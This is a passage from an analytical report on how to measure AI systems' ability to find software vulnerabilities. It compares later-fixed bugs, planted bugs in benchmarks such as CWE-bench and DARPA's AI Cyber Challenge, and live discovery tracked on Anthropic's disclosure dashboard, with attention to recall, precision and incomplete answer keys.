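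| GPT-5.6 Sol, low effort | 3,903 | 11.4% | 7.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high effort | 8,285 | 20.8% | 6.7% |
| Muse Spark 1.3, high effort | 8,372 | 15.9% | 4.8% |

Luna reported more than three times as many findings at very high effort, and about the same share of them matched the key, so the extra findings weren't just padding. Its higher recall came from searching for longer rather than from choosing better. Muse Spark reported the most findings but found fewer listed bugs than Sol.

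Some models also stop reporting bugs too soon. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) tested older models on files with different numbers of vulnerabilities. On C code, Qwen2.5-72B found 91% of the bugs when each file had one, but only 39% when each had nine. Its precision stayed near 100%, so almost all the bugs it did report were real.

The number of bugs a system reports can affect its recall when the answer key lists one bug but the snapshot contains several. If a system stops after finding one real bug and that bug is unlisted, its recall is zero. A system that reports ten possible bugs has a better chance of including the listed one, even if it is no better at telling real bugs from harmless code.

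A large increase in findings to read can bring only a small increase in detections of known bugs. In HoF-Bench, the generated briefing raised the number of successful combinations of model and CVE by 4%, from 493 to 514, while the number of distinct findings rose by 25%, from 1,664 to 2,088. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high effort would rank well above Claude Opus 4.6 at medium effort on recall alone (81% against 68%), but its precision was much lower (59% against 92%).

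### Estimating unseen bugs from overlap

Ecologists use capture-recapture to estimate how many fish are in a lake without catching them all. They mark one catch, release it, and count the marked fish in a second catch. According to *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), researchers have applied this method to software inspection since work by Eick and colleagues, treating each reviewer's list of defects as a catch.

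Suppose one reviewer finds 20 bugs, another finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's bugs. If the second reviewer also found half of all bugs, there are 30 in total. The reviewers found 25 between them, so about 5 remain undiscovered. The estimated total is n₁ × n₂ / m, where n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the lists and m is the number of bugs on both. The Chapman version, (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1, is more reliable when the overlap is small.

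The simple calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The program does not change between the two searches.
- The reviewers work independently, so finding a bug doesn't make the other reviewer more or less likely to find it.
- Each reviewer is equally likely to find any of the bugs.
- Every reported bug is real, and someone can tell when two reports describe the same one.

A fixed snapshot guarantees only the first assumption, but more elaborate models relax some of the others. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018), which uses the method to predict how many bugs a crowd of testers has yet to find, describes four types of model that differ in whether bugs can vary in difficulty and whether testers can vary in skill. The more elaborate models need more data, and *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) puts the minimum for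 suitable estimates at four inspectors.

Violations bias the estimate in different directions. If some bugs are easy for everyone to find, the lists overlap more than they should and the estimate is too low. If each reviewer tends to find what the other misses, the estimate is too high. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* gives an example of the second problem from an earlier study that counted citations by searching separately for labels and names. Authors usually cite by one or the other, so only 21.4% of the label citations also turned up by name, and the estimated total was too high. False reports also inflate the estimate, because two reviewers seldom make the same mistake.

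AI systems violate these assumptions quite badly. The 23 SecPRBench bugs that all eight models missed suggest shared blind spots, which would make an estimate from their overlap too low. In PROBE, other models found 87% of the listed bugs that Luna found in all nine compared runs, but only 5% of those Luna never found. An estimate from the small overlap between Echo's three models could be far too high, because it would rest on single runs and mostly unconfirmed findings.

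Paina and colleagues tested the equal-difficulty assumption. After ten Luna runs they had 7,472 distinct findings. A model that gave every finding the same chance of appearing put the total at 7,577, which would mean the search was almost finished, but the last five runs had added nearly 1,800 new findings. A model with a core of common findings and an endless supply of rare ones fitted the data much better. A repository can't contain endless bugs, so if new findings kept coming, more and more of them would have to be false.

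They also tried to estimate the total from how quickly maintainers fixed bugs. Three standard curves fitted the 18 months of fixes about equally well, but extending them indefinitely gave totals of 13,030, 15,089 and 747,859 bugs. The observed fixes set a minimum for the number of bugs, but the maximum depends almost entirely on which curve is used.

### The same problem in search engines

Researchers who evaluate search engines have dealt with incomplete answer keys for decades, because large collections have too many documents for anyone to judge them all. At the Text Retrieval Conference, a series of evaluations that NIST began in 1992, assessors judge mainly the documents the participating systems rank highest. Scorers usually treat the rest as irrelevant, so a new system gets no credit for finding relevant documents that nobody has judged.

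Zobel (1998) concluded that these evaluations compared systems reliably but overestimated recall, because many relevant documents were never judged. Buckley and Voorhees (2004) proposed bpref, a measure that ignores unjudged documents instead of counting them as irrelevant. Bpref relies on the judged documents being a fair basis for comparison, much as measured recall relies on the listed bugs being one.

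The comparison with security tests is only partly reassuring. The search systems being compared helped choose which documents the assessors judged, whereas an answer key built from advisories usually contains nothing contributed by the systems under test. There is therefore less reason to trust even the ranking of systems in a security test.

In Blair and Maron (1985), lawyers preparing for a court case searched about 40,000 documents and believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant ones. Samples from the documents they had not retrieved showed that the true figure was about 20%. Sampling worked because a lawyer can read a document and judge whether it is relevant. Someone who sampled the code that an AI system had not flagged would have to audit each piece for vulnerabilities, and could miss the same bugs the AI did.

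## Planted bugs and live discovery as other answer keys

Instead of relying on published fixes, an evaluator can plant bugs in a program, or do without an answer key and send a system's findings to the people who maintain the software. Each choice solves some of the problems of later-fixed bugs and creates others:

| Question | Later-fixed bugs | Planted bugs | Live discovery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
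| Is the answer public? | Usually | Only if the evaluator releases it | Not until disclosure |
| Is the key complete? | No | Only for the planted bugs | There is no key |
| Are the bugs realistic? | Yes | Depends on who planted them | Yes |
| Who decides that a finding is correct? | A scoring rule based on an old fix | A scoring rule based on the planted bug | Maintainers or outside reviewers |

### Planting bugs in real code

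Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026) built the 250 tasks in *CWE-bench* by adding new vulnerabilities to real open-source repositories, each with a known CVE. The tasks cover 185 types of weakness from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue. The agent gets the repository and a description of the system and its threat model, but isn't told the type, location or number of the bugs. It has an hour to find and repair them, without internet access.

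A program then sets S to 1 if the patch blocks the exploits for the planted bugs, and F to 1 if the project's normal functions still work. The score is S × F, so an agent that finds every bug but repairs one badly gets zero. The pass rate therefore understates how often agents found the bugs.

The researchers released 100 tasks with their reference patches and kept 150 private. Claude Opus 5.5 came first, passing 67.1% of its attempts and solving 79.2% of the tasks at least once in four tries. The eleven agents' scores on the public and private tasks differed by 2.7 points on average. Six agents did better on the public tasks and five on the private ones, as one would expect if no model had trained on the public answers. If a later model does much better on the public tasks than on the private ones, that may be a sign that it trained on those answers.

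Private planted bugs protect the answers better than private snapshots of disclosed bugs, because a model can't have read an advisory about them. But the original code is still public, so if someone plants a bug by deleting a check, a model that remembers the original file has already seen something close to the fix. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues made sure that the published patch for each repository's real CVE doesn't pass, but a model could still benefit from remembering the rest of the code.

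It is harder to judge whether the planted bugs resemble natural ones. The researchers checked every task by hand against six requirements, such as a realistic instruction and a working reference patch, but none of the six covers whether a developer could plausibly have made the mistake. The mix of bugs is also deliberately broad, with 17 to 40 tasks in each of ten classes, so the overall score doesn't reflect how often each kind occurs in real software.

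Agents can rank quite differently on planted bugs than on natural ones. GLM 5.3 was statistically tied with Claude Opus 5.5 on SecPRBench's later-fixed bugs, but it came last of the eleven agents on CWE-bench, 25 points behind Opus. Planting is only one possible reason, because CWE-bench also requires agents to search the whole repository and repair the bug, while agents on SecPRBench only had to review a single code change and report the bug.

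### The program's other bugs

A planted answer key leaves out the bugs the program already had, which nobody has listed. In CWE-bench, an agent gets no credit for repairing one of these and loses nothing as long as the program still works. The agent also loses nothing for harmless changes to code that was never vulnerable, so CWE-bench can't measure precision. When a test scores individual findings, as Snyk VulnBench 2.0 does, a real bug outside the planted set looks like a false alarm.

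*ZeroDayBench* (Lau, Sloot and colleagues, 2026) uses the same design on a smaller scale, with 22 new critical vulnerabilities placed in open-source programs. According to Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, it tests agents at five levels of information about the bug, which shows how much hints help. Lau, Sloot and colleagues concluded that GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1, all now out of date, could not yet solve the tasks on their own.

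### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The August 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defense research agency DARPA, combined planted bugs with live discovery. Systems from seven teams searched real C and Java programs for about 143 hours without human help.

The scored part of the competition had 63 known bugs. The organisers wrote most of them by hand, modelling them on old public bugs so that the exact answers would not be in any model's training data, according to *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC)* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026). A few were real bugs that nobody had yet made public. Eight of the 48 challenges had no planted bug and tested only whether the systems would find real ones.

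Together the teams found 54 of the 63 planted bugs (86%) and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). DARPA had first announced a total of 70, which put the share found at 77%. The correction alone raised measured recall by nine points, so the total can be wrong even when the bugs are planted. The 86% also combines the results of seven systems, and 30 of the 63 bugs were in code changes that indicated roughly where to look.

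The planted bugs varied greatly in difficulty. Zhang, Park and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer, without a language model, on the parts of the programs that contained them. It found 34 of the 63, including 30 of the 40 in C. The organisers had made many of these easy on purpose because they wanted to test patching.

Some of the other bugs were unlike anything a developer would write by accident. Three were backdoors labelled with the word "flag", as in a hacking contest, and the repair was to delete them. Two bugs in curl sat behind encryption or similar transformations, and no team found either. Five more were the same mistake repeated in one function, so recognising that one pattern could be enough to find 8% of the bugs in the answer key.

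Planting several bugs close together can also hide some of them. In the PDF library PDFBox, the same test program could reach six planted bugs, but one of them made the program hang so often that the tools could not reach two others.

The systems also found real bugs that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18, with patches for 11, while Zhang, Park and colleagues count 25, with patches for 12. If the key had contained only the 63 known bugs, a quarter of the correct discoveries would have been marked wrong by DARPA's count (18 of 72 distinct bugs), and nearly a third by the other (25 of 79).

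The competition avoided this by accepting any input that reliably made a program fail. It multiplied a team's score on each challenge by 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r was the share of its submissions that were accurate. A team lost only about 6% if half its submissions were wrong. Still, Theori lost 16.3 points to these penalties and came third instead of second.

A reproducible failure isn't necessarily a vulnerability, though. The list of 25 includes a memory leak, several out-of-memory failures, and three integer overflows in the same program. Maintainers might call some of these ordinary bugs, and different ways of grouping them could explain part of the gap between 18 and 25.

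### Letting maintainers decide

In live discovery, a system searches current software for vulnerabilities, and the evaluator reports its findings to the maintainers. The evaluator can then count the findings they accept as vulnerabilities, the CVE numbers issued, or the fixes shipped.

These counts measure different things. Acceptance is the most direct measure, because maintainers know which attacks their project is meant to resist. Someone has to decide to issue a CVE number, and one finding can receive two. A shipped fix shows that developers thought the code was worth changing, but they also fix ordinary bugs, and they may leave a real vulnerability alone because it is hard to reach.

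The largest public record of this kind is the dashboard on which Anthropic (2026) tracks the flaws its Claude models have found in open-source software. These were its totals on 2 November 2026:

| Stage | Findings |
| --- | --- |
| Candidates produced by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Judged valid by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
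| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The dashboard comes with a ledger of individual findings. While a finding is secret, the ledger shows a hash, a string of characters computed from the finding's details. When Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can compute the hash again to check that the details haven't changed. This stops Anthropic from rewriting a finding to fit a bug that someone else reported later. The hash doesn't prove the date of discovery, which comes from Anthropic's own records.

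The firms judged 94.2% of the findings they reviewed to be valid. This is a generous measure of precision because, as Anthropic explains, it includes bugs that others had already reported and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, such as those outside the project's threat model. The reviewed findings may also be unrepresentative, since Anthropic prioritises the more severe ones.

Maintainers can be much stricter. By November, curl's developers had received 45 reports from Anthropic (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). Of the 34 reports whose results were available, they had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities. Nine were still undecided, so the final acceptance rate for the 34 will be between 18% and 44%.

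That doesn't contradict the 94.2%, because these reports came from OSS Scanner, which sends maintainers findings that no person has reviewed. Curl is also unusually well audited. But the result does show that the firms' figure is a poor guide to unreviewed reports, and 3,225 of the 5,087 reports on the dashboard went to maintainers without the firms checking them.

Maintainers and models also disagree about severity. Of the findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*).

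### How repair delays distort the count

Garrity works for VulnCheck, the ledger's most persistent critic. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares Anthropic's 37,966 findings with the 217 ledger entries marked as fixed and calls the result a staggering failure.

The comparison is misleading because nearly 33,000 of those findings had not reached a maintainer. Maintainers had patched 12% of the findings they did receive.

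The count of 217 is also too low. The dashboard and the ledger have disagreed from the start:

| Time in 2026 | Patched, according to the dashboard | Marked as fixed in the ledger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May to June | 97 | 27 |
| September | 421 | 202 |
| November | 629 | 217 |

VulnCheck emphasizes that the ledger gained only 15 fixes between September and November, but the dashboard gained 208 over roughly the same period. Garrity suspects careless record-keeping. Another likely reason is that the ledger marks a bug as fixed only when Anthropic reveals it, which would leave out recent fixes. The ledger names a finding's project only after the disclosure window closes, and in September Garrity could identify the project for all 202 fixed entries. VulnCheck's own search found 442 CVEs attributable to Anthropic, so the ledger's total of 217 fixes undercounts the Anthropic findings that turned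 out to be real.

Even an accurate count of fixes understates precision while reports are still arriving. Suppose a company's reports are all correct and maintainers take 90 days to fix each one. If the company sends 100 reports in January and 900 in June, maintainers will have fixed only 10% by the end of June. A company that sent only the 100 January reports would have a fix rate of 100%, although its findings were no better. Anthropic's reports more than tripled between May and November, which means many of them were recent.

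But delay is only part of the explanation. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) already listed 1,596 reported vulnerabilities on 22 May. Even if all 629 patches in November had been for those early vulnerabilities, about 60% of the reports would still have had no patch after five months. Some may have been duplicates that Anthropic later stopped counting. The totals don't show how many of the rest had been rejected by maintainers and how many were still waiting for a fix.

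Counting unanswered reports as wrong is the same mistake as counting every unmatched finding as a false positive. By November, maintainers had not responded to about 1,450 of Anthropic's reports, and the lack of a response is not evidence of whether the bugs are real.

Duplicates make the record harder to interpret. VulnCheck found that ledger entries marked as duplicates had risen from 2 to 1,670 in two months. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate in the ledger as the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings, so the increase mostly shows that Anthropic had been counting some bugs more than once. VulnCheck instead took it as a sign that other people were finding the bugs while Anthropic's reports waited. Its question about how the duplicates affect the 94.2% is better founded.

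Other people sometimes find the same bugs first. Of the bugs in the ledger, Garrity found 18 that developers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) says that rediscovery is becoming more common. From January 2027, the company will wait 30 days instead of 90 before publishing severe bugs, and 45 days before publishing others. Publishing sooner will make the public record more current without making maintainers' decisions more consistent.

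### Precision without recall

Live discovery can measure precision without an answer key if careful reviewers have enough time to judge each finding directly. A previously unknown bug then counts in the system's favour.

Recall also requires the number of bugs the system missed, which nobody knows. Anthropic's 6,009 valid findings could be most of the vulnerabilities in the programs it searched or a small fraction of them. More discoveries could mean a better system, a longer search or buggier programs.

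*Introducing CatastropheBench* (Valentine, 2026) describes a test by the security company ZeroPath that gives agents the source code of current software, including Firefox, nginx and PostgreSQL. An agent succeeds only if it runs its own code inside the target, which the test confirms automatically. ZeroPath plants no bugs, and a given release may have no flaw that would allow this. When no agent succeeds, it is therefore unclear whether the agents missed a flaw or there was none to find.

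A success would be strong evidence that the agent can find serious unknown vulnerabilities. If the agent finds nothing, it may have missed a bug or there may have been none to find, so the result can't be used to calculate recall. Valentine accepts this limitation and presents the test as a tripwire for dangerous ability, which doesn't require knowing how many bugs there are to find.

### The case for later-fixed bugs

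The main advantage of later-fixed bugs over live discovery is that an evaluator can repeat the test, running next year's model on the same snapshot and scoring it against the same key. In live discovery, reporting a bug usually leads to a fix, so the next system searches different code. An evaluator could test later systems on the old version, but the bug would then be a later-fixed one with a public answer.

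Maintainers have also already judged the fixed bugs. Anthropic has to wait months to learn whether developers will act on a report, while a fix commit records that decision. Live discoveries become answer keys once they are fixed, as AISLE's did when the company built HoF-Bench from its earlier findings. Maintainers can be wrong, since some fixes are incomplete and some fixed bugs were never vulnerabilities, but they had no part in the test.

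Tests that use planted bugs can also be repeated if the bugs are kept private, so the objections to planting are that the bugs may be unrealistic and take effort to create. Bugs that were later fixed are real developer mistakes, with natural causes and surrounding code, so an evaluator doesn't have to wonder whether an agent found one because it looked out of place. They can still be an unrepresentative sample, but nobody designed them to be found or to defeat a particular tool.

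Both methods take much more manual work than collecting bugs that were later fixed. For each CWE-bench task, the researchers had to plant bugs, write exploits and a reference patch, and review the result by hand. They produced 250 tasks, whereas ARVO, which finds its fixes automatically, has more than 6,000 bugs. Live discovery needs expert judgement for every new finding, and even with six outside firms, Anthropic had reviewed only 17% of its candidates by November.

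Low cost also allows a larger sample. A gap of four percentage points between two systems means little on ZeroDayBench's 22 bugs, because it amounts to less than one bug, but on 1,000 later-fixed bugs it would be 40 bugs. A larger sample doesn't correct for leaked answers or missing bugs, so it helps most in comparing systems with similar exposure to the public fixes.
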